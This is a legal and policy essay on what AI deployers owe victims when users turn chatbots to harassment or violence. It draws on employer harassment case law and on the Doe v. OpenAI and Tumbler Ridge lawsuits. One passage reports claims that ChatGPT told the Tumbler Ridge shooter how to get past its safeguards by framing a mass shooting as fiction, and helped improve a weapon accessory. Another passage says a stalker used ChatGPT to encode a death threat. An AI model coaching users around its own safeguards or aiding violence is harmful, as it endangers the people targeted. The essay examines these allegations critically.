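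Mark could weaken the watermark by paraphrasing the text, or avoid it by running a model without one on his own computer. The watermark would also identify only the system, not the user. A company could add a code for each account, but then anyone who obtained the key could trace other anonymous writers, including people with good reasons to hide. It would be safer to use the watermark to find the right company and let that company's staff search for the account.

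With shared intake, Anna would send her messages once to an independent organization instead of contacting each company herself. The organization would check them, run the available detectors and pass the report to the deployers most likely involved. European law already gives some expert organizations, known as trusted flaggers, a recognized role in reporting illegal content to online platforms. A French one sent 29,640 notices in 2025, after which platforms removed 28,800 pieces of content, according to Better Internet for Kids' *Point de Contact transparency report 2025*. INACH's *digiQ’s 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report* found that platforms removed over 85 percent of the illegal hate speech that expert organizations reported through special channels, whereas Facebook took a median of 41 days to assess notices from ordinary users.

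Those organizations could usually point to a post that the platform could look up, which Anna cannot do. Shared intake would also expose private and humiliating material to more people. The organization could reduce that risk by first sending companies a few distinctive sentences, then sending the full messages only to a company that found a match.

Companies would still need to forward reports to one another. If Anna writes to the developer, it should pass her report to the firm that holds Mark's account, just as UPS required supervisors with no authority over Brock to report him to someone who had it. The developer would need to identify the business customer that generated the text, which it could do from its own records if it keeps them. It should not forward the report if that firm appears to be the wrongdoer, or if Anna objects because she thinks Mark works there. In those cases the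 developer itself would have to investigate the firm and could cut off its access to the model.

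## What counts as a sufficient response

Once a report about Mark reaches the right company, it has to decide what to do about him. Employers face the same decision when an employee complains of harassment by a coworker, and courts judge their response by whether it was prompt and "reasonably calculated to end the harassment."

The Ninth Circuit applied that standard in Ellison v. Brady (1991). Kerry Ellison, who worked in an Internal Revenue Service office in California, received strange love letters from a colleague, Sterling Gray. A supervisor told Gray to leave her alone, and he moved to another office. He then filed union grievances, and the agency agreed to let him return after six months if he promised not to bother Ellison. A trial judge dismissed her case, but the appeals court revived it. As far as the judges could tell, nobody had reprimanded Gray or warned him that he could lose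 his job if he bothered her again. They held that a remedy's adequacy depends on whether it can stop the person responsible, though a court may also consider whether it would deter others.

Ten years later, in Swenson v. Potter, the same court overturned a jury verdict against the Postal Service. A postal worker had complained about a coworker, and managers separated the two and investigated, but did not find enough evidence to discipline the coworker. The Ninth Circuit distinguished the temporary steps an employer takes while it investigates from the permanent ones it takes afterward, and treated a prompt investigation as the most important immediate step. An employer that investigates in good faith does not have to punish someone whose guilt it cannot establish.

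A response that is reasonable at first can become inadequate. In Intlekofer v. Turnage (1992), the Ninth Circuit faulted the Veterans Administration for continuing to counsel a harasser after counseling had failed to stop him. Courts judge each step by what the employer knew at the time, so an employer that learns a step has failed must do more.

This test is harder to apply to a deployer than to an employer, who can usually end harassment at work by dismissing the harasser. If the deployer bans Mark, he can no longer use its chatbot against Anna, but he can still write to her himself or use another company's chatbot. A court would have to decide whether the deployer must try to end only its own part in the wrong or also do something about the rest. Both issues arise in current lawsuits against OpenAI.

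### Doe v. OpenAI

A woman using the name Jane Doe is suing OpenAI in California over her former boyfriend's harassment. Her *Complaint* (2026) describes how the company allegedly responded to its own system's warning about him and then to hers. She had not seen his chats when she sued, and her account of his dealings with OpenAI comes largely from emails on which he had blind-copied her.

On August 28, 2025, OpenAI deactivated the man's account for activity it classified as "Mass Casualty Weapons." He appealed, and the company rejected the appeal the same day, saying it had carefully reviewed the account and would not consider further appeals. This was a fast and severe response to a suspected weapons threat. The next day OpenAI wrote that it had "incorrectly deactivated" the account, apologized and restored it.

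Under Swenson, a company may drop an accusation after an honest investigation, so reversing a ban is not necessarily a failure. The flag may have been a false alarm. The man was using ChatGPT to write papers on sleep apnea, and a classifier could conceivably mistake one of them, on a claim about 400 million "in-utero asphyxiations" a night, for something about weapons. But Doe alleges that the chats also named people he was stalking. A reviewer who checked only whether he was planning a mass killing could have correctly cleared him of that and still missed the danger to Doe.

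Part of her case against the reviewer is weaker than it looks. She lists a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" among the contents of the account when OpenAI restored it, but later explains that the title comes from a screenshot the man sent her around September 25. That was almost four weeks after the reinstatement, so it is unclear whether the conversation existed in August. Another title in the screenshot, "Fetal suffocation calculation," may not concern violence. The law professor Eugene Volokh guesses, in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026), that it refers to the man's theory that mothers' sleep apnea asphyxiates fetuses.

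Within days of the reinstatement, the man gave OpenAI a new reason to review his account. He complained to its safety team that he had not got his paid subscription back, and included a link to a ChatGPT report that scored Doe's behavior and gave her full name. The team told him to check that he had logged in to the right account. He replied that this was "a matter of life or death" and that he was writing 215 scientific papers so fast that he had no time to read them. According to Doe, OpenAI then restored his subscription. Someone handling a login problem might reasonably leave such a link unopened. But the Sixth Circuit expected UPS supervisors to pass on harassment they noticed, and a deployer could expect its support staff to pass on messages like these.

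Doe wrote to OpenAI herself on November 13. She gave the man's name and email address, called him her "ex-boyfriend and stalker," described the reports he was sending to her relatives and business contacts, and asked for a permanent ban. Few victims could give a deployer more information to act on. The next day a support employee called her report "extremely serious and troubling" and said OpenAI was carefully reviewing the information, but Doe says she heard nothing more.

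A reply within a day does nothing by itself to stop a stalker. Under Swenson, OpenAI should have begun investigating at once, and it could have suspended the account while it did so. Its silence does not prove that nobody investigated, since a company may have privacy reasons for not telling one person what it did about another. The stronger evidence of an inadequate response is that the man could apparently still use ChatGPT. On December 31, 48 days after Doe's report, he allegedly used it to convert a death threat into Base64, a code that represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols. He sent the result to Doe and members of her family and told them to have an AI decode it. If he used the account she had reported, OpenAI had either left it open or reopened it.

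Police arrested the man in January 2026, and prosecutors charged him with four felonies involving bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him incompetent to stand trial. In April it ordered his release because the state had taken too long to move him to a mental health facility.

OpenAI said it suspended the alleged stalker's account on April 8, when it was first informed of the situation, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). That was the day before Doe sued and almost five months after her report. OpenAI therefore has to explain what happened to the report, or why receiving it did not count as being informed. The company also said it had continued to improve how ChatGPT recognizes and responds to signs of distress.

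Doe asked the court for an emergency order requiring OpenAI to cut the man off, keep him from opening new accounts, and tell her if he tried to get back in, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Should Court Order OpenAI to Cut off ChatGPT Access* (2026). On April 13, Judge Harold Kahn ordered the company to keep the account suspended until a hearing on May 6 and to give her lawyers the chat logs. He did not decide whether OpenAI's earlier response had been adequate.

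OpenAI objected that such an order could violate the man's right to free speech. It cited Packingham v. North Carolina, in which the Supreme Court struck down a state law that kept registered sex offenders off social media. Volokh agreed that the order raised serious concerns, particularly because the man was not a party to the case and had no chance to be heard. He saw no First Amendment problem if OpenAI itself chose to ban someone. A law that gave deployers a defense for banning users would fall between the two, because it would give companies a financial reason to remove people without ordering them to do so.

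Doe must also prove that OpenAI's failures caused her harm. Robert Tauler, a lawyer not involved in the case, called causation "very attenuated" in Daily Journal's *Lawsuit claims OpenAI model fueled man's violent breakdown* (2026). A ban in November would have stopped the man from using that account to produce more reports or encode his threat. But he also threatened her by voicemail and text message, which he could have done without ChatGPT. A jury could find that OpenAI responded badly and still hold it responsible for only some of the harm that followed.

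### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

Doe complains that OpenAI left an account open. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI closed the account, but the plaintiffs argue it should have done more.

In June 2025 OpenAI flagged and banned the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in British Columbia who had repeatedly described gun violence to ChatGPT. Employees discussed whether to tell the police. According to *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026), the company decided that her messages did not meet its threshold, which required evidence of an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others. Van Rootselaar opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. On February 10, 2026, when she was 18, she killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and finally herself. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote to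 the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted police to the banned account, according to *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (The Canadian Press, 2026).

Victims and their families sued OpenAI and Altman in California. On September 2, 2026, teachers, students and a principal who had been at the school filed further suits, alleging that OpenAI made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities (The Straits Times, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026). Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* reported a total of 37 claims.

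The province of British Columbia filed its own suit on September 21. The province alleges that OpenAI's reviewers recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that the company's leaders refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy," its lawyers wrote.

OpenAI asked the court to dismiss dozens of the claims, arguing that they belonged in British Columbia. The witnesses and records are there, and the shooting raises questions about the province's policing, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools (Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026)). The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, answered that the decision not to report Van Rootselaar was made in the United States. The choice of court could affect which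 law applies, and a Canadian judge would not have to follow California precedents about a duty to warn.

Under the employers' test, the ban was a strong response to what OpenAI had seen. But a banned user could open another account and had an obvious reason to try. Whether OpenAI then had to do more depends on when it learned, or should have learned, of the second account. If it could have set up its systems to match the two accounts by phone number, payment card or device but had not, a jury might find that the ban was never reasonably calculated to keep her out. If she changed all her details, OpenAI has a stronger defense.

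The alleged disagreement between the reviewers and their managers would also matter at a trial. If the people who knew the most about Van Rootselaar thought the police should know, OpenAI would have trouble arguing that the danger was not apparent. A company is free to reject an employee's recommendation, and senior managers may have good reasons to be more cautious about calling the police than the reviewers who read the chats. A written record of the managers' reasons would help OpenAI if they were good.

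It is less certain that a telephone call would have prevented the shooting. Almost eight months passed between the ban and the attack. The police might have found weapons or got the teenager into treatment, or they might have left after she denied everything. The plaintiffs have to show that a report would probably have made a difference, but they do not have to prove it with certainty.

### What ChatGPT told the shooter

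Both sides rely on Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI had tried to keep them sealed, citing privacy, the continuing police investigation and the Stored Communications Act, a U.S. law that restricts the disclosure of people's electronic communications. On December 3, 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled that most of the material should become public, apart from tactical advice and conversations about making weapons and explosives. Neither the RCMP nor the province had asked her to seal the material. She also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT.

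The journalist Mark Follman had already reported on the conversations for *Mother Jones*, using unnamed sources. In his account, ChatGPT praised a weapon accessory that Van Rootselaar had made and told her how to improve it. It also explained how to get around its safeguards by presenting a mass shooting as fictional or hypothetical. *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026) quotes the chatbot's advice, "You can still be twisted," followed by "Just be clever about it."

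OpenAI says the plaintiffs quoted and described the conversations selectively. Its motion to dismiss became public with fewer redactions on December 7. IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarizes OpenAI's account. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times. The plaintiffs claim that an update in fall 2025 made violent content easier for her to get. OpenAI replies that after a series of safety messages she complained about the new model and said she would use other AI tools, and that her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90 percent.

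The two accounts are compatible, because a chatbot that refused 1,800 requests may still have answered others it should have refused. The figure may also help the plaintiffs. Each refusal suggests that OpenAI's system detected a problem with a request, so 1,800 refusals to one person make it harder to argue that nobody could have noticed her. How much harder depends on how many came after the ban and what the requests were about, since chatbots also refuse many harmless requests.

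The drop in Van Rootselaar's use of ChatGPT is more relevant to causation. If she had largely stopped using it months before the attack, OpenAI can argue that its product had little to do with her final preparations. The plaintiffs can answer that she had already received the advice they complain about, and that their main claim is about the phone call OpenAI did not make in June.

### Whether deployers have a duty to protect

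OpenAI's broader defense is that it had no duty to call anyone. In Tarasoff, the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who determines, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to another person must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

The duty is therefore broader than a duty to call the police. Poddar's therapist had done that, but the officers let him go because he seemed rational and promised to stay away from Tarasoff. The steps that reasonable care requires depend on the circumstances. California has since written the rule into a statute, under which therapists satisfy the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police. According to Lior, 29 states require therapists to warn or protect, 17 more allow it, and four have not recognized a duty.

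Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, proposes a narrow duty to warn. She bases it on the principle behind Tarasoff that someone with special knowledge of a danger and a particular responsibility for the dangerous person should act on that knowledge. If a deployer's classifier flags a user and its staff then read his chats, the company may know more about his plans than his family does. The duty would let courts examine what the company's employees did without first deciding whether a chatbot is a product or explaining why the model wrote what it did. She considers Tumbler Ridge relatively straightforward because OpenAI's staff had reviewed the flagged material.

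She also raises several problems. Trained therapists are poor at predicting violence, and content reviewers have less training and never meet the user. Poddar named his victim, but a user who fantasizes about shootings may have no target in mind, so it is unclear whom the company should protect. Even in cases about therapists, courts disagree about how closely the danger must be tied to a particular person. And a rule that pushed companies to report their users could give the government private information that it would otherwise need a warrant to get.

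In the Tumbler Ridge motion, OpenAI objects that it is not in a therapist's position, according to IT之家. The objection has some force, because a therapist agrees to treat a particular patient and meets him repeatedly, while OpenAI accepts almost anyone who signs up. A court could easily find that OpenAI has no more of a special relationship with its users than a telephone company has with its customers. But a telephone company does not review suspicious calls and decide whether to report the caller. The plaintiffs can argue that OpenAI took on some responsibility when it created a system for doing so, had people use it to evaluate Van Rootselaar, and then dropped the matter. Courts often impose a duty on someone who starts to help and does it carelessly, but usually only if this left the victim worse off or someone relied on the help. Reliance would be hard to show here, because the people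 of Tumbler Ridge did not know that OpenAI was watching.

OpenAI could win this argument and still lose the case, because the plaintiffs also allege that ChatGPT encouraged Van Rootselaar and gave her useful advice. A defendant who added to the danger can be liable without a special relationship. Courts may well find OpenAI liable for what its chatbot wrote but not for failing to call the police.

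Doe has an easier case on several of these points. OpenAI did not have to work out who was in danger, because she told it. Nor did it need to predict violence to see that a man was using ChatGPT to harass her. She already knew he was dangerous, so merely warning her of that would have added little. If OpenAI had a duty to protect her, the obvious way to meet it in November would have been to close his account.

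### What each response can stop

Deployers have several options besides banning a user and calling the police. Each affects a determined user differently, and each does some harm if the company has misjudged the user.

| Response | What it can stop | What it leaves open | Cost if the user is innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning the user | Careless or impulsive misuse | Anything he is determined to do; he may also hide it better | Small, though he learns that the company is watching |
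| Restricting the account, for example by blocking messages about a named person | The specific misuse | Rephrased requests | He loses some legitimate uses |
| Banning the account | All use through that account | New accounts and other companies' chatbots | He loses his work, chat history and access to the service |
| Blocking new accounts | Easy returns after a ban | New phones and cards, and other services | The company collects more personal data, and may lock out people who share his device |
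| Changing the model | The same misuse by other users, including those nobody has reported | Requests that look innocent | Everyone gets more refusals |
| Telling the victim | Harm that she can avoid once she knows | Anything she cannot avoid | She fears someone harmless, and his private thoughts become known |
| Telling the police | Possibly the crime itself, on or off the service | Cases the police do not pursue | An investigation, and in the worst case an armed visit to his home |

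A warning might be reasonably calculated to end the problem after a first insulting message. But Mark sent hundreds of messages in the voices of invented strangers, and nobody could expect a warning to stop him. The deployer should suspend him while it checks Anna's evidence and ban him if the evidence holds up. If he comes back with another email address, the ban has failed, and under the reasoning in Intlekofer the deployer then has to try something stronger, such as blocking his phone number and payment card.

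Blocking people more effectively requires knowing more about them. A deployer that asks only for an email address can do little about repeat offenders. Requiring a passport would help a great deal, but it would also shut out people who have none and create a database that thieves would want. For most services, checking accounts against the phone numbers, cards and devices of banned users seems a sensible minimum. Many companies already have this information, and the check affects only accounts that match.

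Changing the model is the only response that protects people whose stalkers nobody has reported. It may also work on users who evade a ban, if OpenAI is right that safer answers drove Van Rootselaar away. But by OpenAI's account she left for other AI tools, which may have been less careful. The change also affects novelists who write about shootings. A deployer that built its service on another company's model often cannot retrain it and would have to rely on filters or ask the developer for a fix.

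Wrongful bans are common enough to need a remedy. Anthropic overturned about one in ten of the bans that users appealed in the first half of 2026. But an appeal can also restore a dangerous user's access, as Doe's case shows. She has asked the court to make OpenAI keep earlier safety flags on file and stop reversing them without a documented review and justification. The next person to handle a complaint could then see that OpenAI had banned the user before and why it had let him back, though reviewers could still make honest mistakes. An employee who received Doe's report in November with the August ban attached would have had more reason to pass it on quickly.

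The deployer should also tell Anna what it decided, without sharing Mark's chats, so that she can watch for messages from elsewhere if it has banned him. Warning a victim who has not complained is harder to justify, because the deployer might have misunderstood the user and the victim might confront him. A warning makes more sense when the chats name the victim and describe a specific plan to hurt her.

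### When to tell the police

A deployer that reports more users to the police may catch more attackers, but it also sends the police after more people who were only angry or writing fiction. Suppose a company bans 1,000 people in a year for violent conversations, and ten of them are planning an attack. If it reports only those who seem about to act, it might report five people, two of them attackers. If it reports everyone who seems capable of violence, it might report 200, eight of them attackers. The lower threshold catches six more attackers and exposes 189 more innocent people to a police investigation.

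Many people would accept that trade if the alternative were six school shootings. The trade looks worse if most of the attackers would have given up anyway, or if the police could not investigate 200 reports properly and overlooked the important ones. The harm to innocent people would also be uneven, since a police visit is more dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis. A company could reduce the harm by sending only the relevant messages, explaining how confident it is, and having someone trained in threat assessment decide whether to report.

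Human review reduces users' privacy even if nobody calls the police. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two ChatGPT users, in a proposed class action, accuse OpenAI of misleading them about privacy by letting "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without consent. OpenAI also faces lawsuits for allegedly doing too little about conversations it had read.

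Federal privacy law does not fully excuse a company for failing to report a danger. Even if the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, a company may give messages to an American government agency when it believes in good faith that there is an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. But the Act does not require this disclosure, and a danger that may be months away is hard to describe as an emergency.

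In 2025, OpenAI's threshold for referring a user to the police was close to the wording of that exception. Since the shooting, the company has promised better detection of repeat offenders and procedures for referring "potential threats" to the police, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). Better detection would address the shooter's second account, and the referral procedures would address the decision not to call the police. How much the referral practice changes depends on what counts as a potential threat, which could mean anyone who repeatedly describes gun violence or only people who have a target and a weapon.

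A defense for deployers would be vague in the same way. If a law excused a company that "acted promptly" on what it learned, OpenAI could point out that it banned Van Rootselaar months before the attack, and the plaintiffs would reply that it should have called the police. A legislature could settle the point as California did for therapists, by specifying when the company must notify someone and what satisfies that duty. Any threshold it chose would look wrong after an attack by someone the company did not report, or after the police hurt someone who was never going to attack anyone.

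## How complaint systems have worked for harassed employees

To use the employer defense, a company must also prove that the victim unreasonably failed to complain. The AI equivalent would let Mark's deployer argue that Anna never wrote to it, or wrote too late. Employers have used the defense since 1998, and researchers have studied how many victims complain, what happens to them afterward, and how judges treat those who stay silent.

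### When fear excuses silence

Most federal appeals courts have expected employees to complain quickly even if they were afraid. *Take a Closer Look*, a 2025 law journal article by Zhou, describes many of the rulings. In Shaw v. AutoZone (1999), the Seventh Circuit held that an employee's "subjective fears of confrontation, unpleasantness or retaliation" did not excuse her from alerting her employer. Two years later it ruled against an Allstate employee who endured more than four years of harassment and reported her supervisor only after he retired. The judges reasoned that the employer's defense would be "a dead letter" if the mere possibility of retaliation were a good excuse. They added that the law could penalize an employer that did retaliate. But to use that protection, an employee has to suffer the retaliation first and then win a claim about it.

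The Eleventh Circuit was even stricter in Walton v. Johnson & Johnson Services (2003). The plaintiff's supervisor harassed and assaulted her over about three months, and once pulled out a gun while they were alone. She reported the last incident within five days, but that was about two and a half months after the first. The court held that the gun did not excuse the delay, because the supervisor had not threatened her with it or said her job was at risk.

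A delay of about the same length defeated the claim in Pinkerton v. Colorado Department of Transportation (2009). The plaintiff's supervisor began asking her about her breasts and her sex life in December 2002, and she contacted the department's civil rights administrator on February 19, 2003. The Tenth Circuit held that a "generalized fear of retaliation" did not explain the wait. Judge Ebel dissented, partly because one vulgar remark may not be serious enough to violate Title VII. An employee who waits until there is a pattern that would support a claim may therefore find that she has waited too long.

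Some courts accept fear as an excuse for not complaining if the employee can support it with evidence. In Leopold v. Baccarat (2001), the Second Circuit required proof that the employer had ignored or resisted similar complaints, or had punished people for making them. In 2012, the Sixth Circuit let FedEx employees take their case to a jury because a jury could find that their supervisor had made a credible threat when they talked about reporting him.

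The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., was more lenient about timing in Greene v. Dalton (1999). A Navy employee reported her supervisor a month after an 11-day series of incidents that included a sexual assault. The court said the defense was "not intended to punish the plaintiff merely for being dilatory." To escape all liability without a trial, the Navy had to show that any reasonable person would have come forward early enough to keep the harassment from becoming severe or pervasive. Any complaint made after the assault would have been too late to do that, so the court left the question of her delay to a jury.

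Courts also disagree about employees who take their complaints to a union. In 1999 a federal trial judge in Pennsylvania faulted a railroad employee for telling her union representative instead of filing a grievance. The same year, the Fifth Circuit held in Watts v. Kroger that complaining to the union was a reasonable way to avoid harm (Byun, 2021, *Reexamining Reasonableness*).

### Minarsky v. Susquehanna County

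The best-known ruling for an employee who had not reported harassment is the Third Circuit's *Minarsky v. Susquehanna Cnty* (2018), decided during the #MeToo movement. Sheri Minarsky was a part-time secretary in the veterans' affairs department of a Pennsylvania county. On Fridays she worked for the department's director, Thomas Yadlosky, in an area away from other county employees. She alleged that over about four years he tried to kiss her each Friday before he left, embraced her from behind and phoned her at home on her days off.

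On her first day, Minarsky had read and signed the county's harassment policy, which told employees to report a harassing supervisor to the chief clerk or a county commissioner. But Yadlosky repeatedly warned her not to trust those officials, and she needed her pay for her daughter's cancer treatment. She also knew that the chief clerk had reprimanded Yadlosky for embracing another woman. He had joked about the reprimand afterward and said he could do whatever he wanted in their building. The chief clerk reprimanded him again over an incident with a different woman, but put neither incident in his personnel file.

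In 2013 Minarsky told her doctor about the harassment and, on the doctor's advice, emailed Yadlosky to ask him to stop. A coworker overheard a friend of Minarsky's discussing it and told the chief clerk. Yadlosky admitted the allegations and the county fired him. *A #MeToo Moment* (Houseman, 2020) reports that Minarsky later said her new supervisor gave her more work and asked who else she had caused to be fired. She eventually quit.

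The trial judge ruled for the county without a trial because Minarsky had known about the policy and stayed silent for years, and the county had acted as soon as it heard. The Third Circuit sent both parts of the defense to a jury. It thought a jury might see the firing as a sign that the county had finally lost patience with Yadlosky rather than as evidence that its policy worked. A jury might also find Minarsky's silence reasonable, given Yadlosky's power over her and what she knew about the earlier reprimand. The judges cited surveys showing that most victims do not report harassment, and wrote that there may be "a certain fallacy" in the idea that reporting will end it.

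The court held only that a jury should decide whether Minarsky had acted reasonably, and it said the jury should consider specific fears, not generalized ones. Her evidence was also unusually good, because she could show that her employer had dealt with earlier misconduct by the same man and failed to stop it. That might have met even the Second Circuit's test in Leopold.

Other appeals courts do not have to follow Minarsky, as the law firm Felhaber pointed out to Minnesota employers. A year later the Seventh Circuit decided Hunt v. Wal-Mart, which Ryb describes in *The Privatization of Sexual Harassment Adjudication and the Eclipse of Civil Rights* (2026). Tristana Hunt worked overnight at an Illinois store with Daniel Watson, an assistant manager who could fire her. By her account, he made daily comments about her breasts, rubbed her shoulders and once grabbed her phone to look for nude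 pictures. She reported him after four months. The store manager interviewed only the two of them and left them working together during the eight-day investigation, then concluded that nothing corroborated her account and asked Watson to retake the company's harassment training.

Another employee, Toyanna Campbell, had complained about Watson the year before. Wal-Mart gave Watson two written warnings and moved him to the overnight shift, where he met Hunt. Under company policy, investigators were supposed to consider similar earlier allegations, but the store manager did not consider Campbell's. The Seventh Circuit still ruled for Wal-Mart because it had an effective policy and investigated promptly, and because Hunt had waited four months to complain. Some of these details come from Hunt's own brief, and the case ended without a trial that might have changed this account.

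### How many victims complain

In 2016, EEOC commissioners Chai Feldblum and Victoria Lipnic published a task force's review of research on workplace harassment, which found that formal action was the least common response. About 70 percent of harassed employees never spoke to a supervisor, manager or union representative about the harassment, and at most 13 percent filed a formal complaint. Most victims avoided the harasser, played down what had happened or tried to endure it. They expected managers to disbelieve them, blame them or do nothing, and they feared retaliation.

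A 2008 review by the psychologists Lilia Cortina and Jennifer Berdahl, which Houseman cites, similarly found that between a quarter and a third of victims reported the harassment to someone in the organization, and 2 to 20 percent filed a formal complaint.

According to research that Zhou cites, only 15 percent of those who reported harassment did so soon enough for courts to consider the report timely. If that figure and the task force's applied to the same group of 100 harassed employees, about 30 would report and only four or five would do so in time. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different studies, but it suggests that judges use a standard of reasonable behavior that very few victims meet.

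Even fewer victims go to the government. In 2018 Carly McCann and two colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst studied 46,210 sexual harassment charges that employees had filed with the EEOC or state agencies between 2012 and 2016. They estimated that about 5 million people experience sexual harassment at work each year and that 99.8 percent of them never file a charge, since only about 9,200 charges are filed a year. The 5 million figure is much less certain than the number of charges. Ryb estimates from EEOC filings that there are a little over 58,000 victims a year, nearly 90 times fewer. Her estimate is probably much too low, because it assumes that the 6 to 13 percent of victims who file formal complaints all go to the EEOC, when many may complain only to their employers.

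### What happens to those who complain

Several studies suggest that fear of retaliation is realistic. Pamela Hewitt Loy and Lea Stewart interviewed 138 state employees for a study published in 1984. According to Houseman, they found that about 62 percent experienced retaliation such as a poor evaluation, a transfer or the loss of a promotion after reporting harassment. In a 1989 U.S. Navy survey, a third of the victims who reported harassment said their peers had ridiculed them for it.

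The most quoted figure is that 75 percent of employees who spoke out against mistreatment faced some form of retaliation. The EEOC's task force cited it from a 2003 study by Cortina and Vicki Magley, who surveyed 1,167 public-sector employees. The study covered workplace mistreatment in general, not only sexual harassment, and it counted social retaliation such as shunning as well as career damage. It therefore doesn't show that three-quarters of people who report sexual harassment lose pay or promotions.

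About two-thirds of the charges in the University of Massachusetts study included an allegation of retaliation. People who file charges are hardly typical, since an employee whose complaint ended the harassment has little reason to go to the government. All of these figures also depend on employees' accounts of their employers' motives, and a manager may have had another reason for a bad evaluation.

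The research makes it hard to call fear of retaliation an "unfounded suspicion," as the Seventh Circuit did in the Allstate case. The court's practical point still has some merit, because an average across many workplaces doesn't show what a particular employer would have done. An employee who never complained can't prove that her employer would have punished her. She can only point to how it treated other people, which she may not know.

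### Whether procedures reduce harassment

The sociologists Frank Dobbin and Alexandra Kalev tested complaint procedures and training in *The Promise and Peril of Sexual Harassment Programs* (2019). They had no reliable measure of harassment inside companies, so they followed 805 American companies over 32 years and compared the share of women in management before and after each company adopted a program. Women often quit after being harassed, so a program that reduces harassment should help a company keep women who are managers or could become managers.

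After companies introduced grievance procedures for sexual harassment, the share of women in management tended to fall. Dobbin and Kalev think this is because the procedures often lead to retaliation and rarely satisfy the person complaining. The share also fell after training for ordinary employees, which usually lists forbidden behavior, but rose after training for managers, which taught them to notice problems and step in. Zhou's description of the study as showing that training reduces the number of women in management is true only of the training for ordinary employees.

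These results are suggestive, but women leave management for many other reasons. A company might also adopt a procedure because it already has a harassment problem, and the harassment could be what drives women away. Dobbin and Kalev tried to separate the programs' effects from other differences between companies, but statistical controls can't rule this out completely. Zhou's article and Ryb's both quote the two sociologists' blunter verdict that the programs "may be managerial snake oil," but the study is stronger evidence against the assumption that complaint procedures help than for the claim that they do harm.

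The training may explain some of this. Elizabeth Tippett, a law professor, analyzed 74 sets of training materials for a study published in 2018. Zhou reports that most relied on content from the 1980s and 1990s, and that they advised victims to go to the employer but offered few other practical options. That advice helps employees only if the complaint procedure works. It also protects the employer, because it strengthens the argument that an employee who didn't complain acted unreasonably.

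### How judges treat a written policy

*Don't Train Your Employees and Cancel Your "1-800" Harassment Hotline*, a 2001 article by David Sherwyn, Michael Heise and Zev Eigen, examined how federal courts had applied the new defense in its first years. An employer needs a policy good enough to satisfy a judge, but it also has to prove that the victim failed to complain, so it benefits if victims do not use the policy. The article concluded that an employer that cared only about liability would do best "by not offering a hotline" (quoted in Byun) or any other easy and anonymous way to report. Planning this would take remarkable cynicism, but an employer could get the same result by leaving a confusing procedure as it is.

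Eigen and Sherwyn returned to the subject in 2015 with Nicholas Menillo. They studied 213 cases and, in Zhou's account, found only one in which a court had applied the defense and ruled for the employee. In that case the employer had conceded that the employee fully used its complaint procedure. Some of the other employees may still have received something. A ruling that sends a case to a jury, as the Sixth Circuit's did in Sandra Clark's suit against UPS, does not decide who wins, but an employer that loses such a ruling may well settle.

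Judges were deferring to employers' internal systems before 1998. *When Organizations Rule* (2011), by Lauren Edelman and four colleagues, examined 1,024 federal civil rights opinions from 1965 to 1999 for cases in which judges treated the existence of a policy or procedure as evidence that the employer had complied with the law, without examining how it worked in practice. This deference increased over time. It was most common when the plaintiff had little power and when the legal theory required the judge to assess features of an organization that outsiders can't observe directly.

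Edelman argues that employers and judges influence each other. The law bans discrimination but gives little detail on how employers should prevent it, so they create policies and offices that look like compliance. As these become common, judges start to see them as what a responsible employer does. Supreme Court decisions in 1998 then made policies part of the legal test. Because the sample ends in 1999, it shows little about the defense itself, but it suggests that repealing the defense alone would not make judges more skeptical of written policies.

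### Two proposals to change course

Zhou wants Congress to abolish the defense. She argues that it gives employers little reason to do more than adopt a standard policy, because judges often accept such a policy as proof of reasonable care and then dismiss the claim over the victim's delay in reporting. She also objects that judges decide these issues before trial, although what is reasonable depends heavily on the facts. In Barrett, the Virginia flooring case, a jury found the employee's silence reasonable, but the judge overturned the verdict. Zhou also considers a compromise, the doctrine of avoidable consequences, which California uses to reduce damages without defeating the claim.

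Zhou blames the Supreme Court for some problems that later judges created. In Faragher, the Court denied Boca Raton the defense partly because the city never gave its policy to the lifeguards, though Zhou writes that the plaintiffs in both 1998 cases knew about their employers' policies. Under the Court's reasoning, a policy that existed only on paper was not enough. This gives some support to a milder reform in which courts keep the defense and apply it as the justices did in Faragher.

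Ryb has a different objection, which she thinks would remain even if complaint systems worked better. Sexual harassment at work is a form of discrimination, and Title VII gave victims the right to have a court say so publicly. Because the defense makes the employer's procedure decisive, in practice a private company rules on whether someone has violated a civil right. Companies also approach complaints as managers who want to restore good relations and avoid disruption, and they may treat discrimination as a personality conflict.

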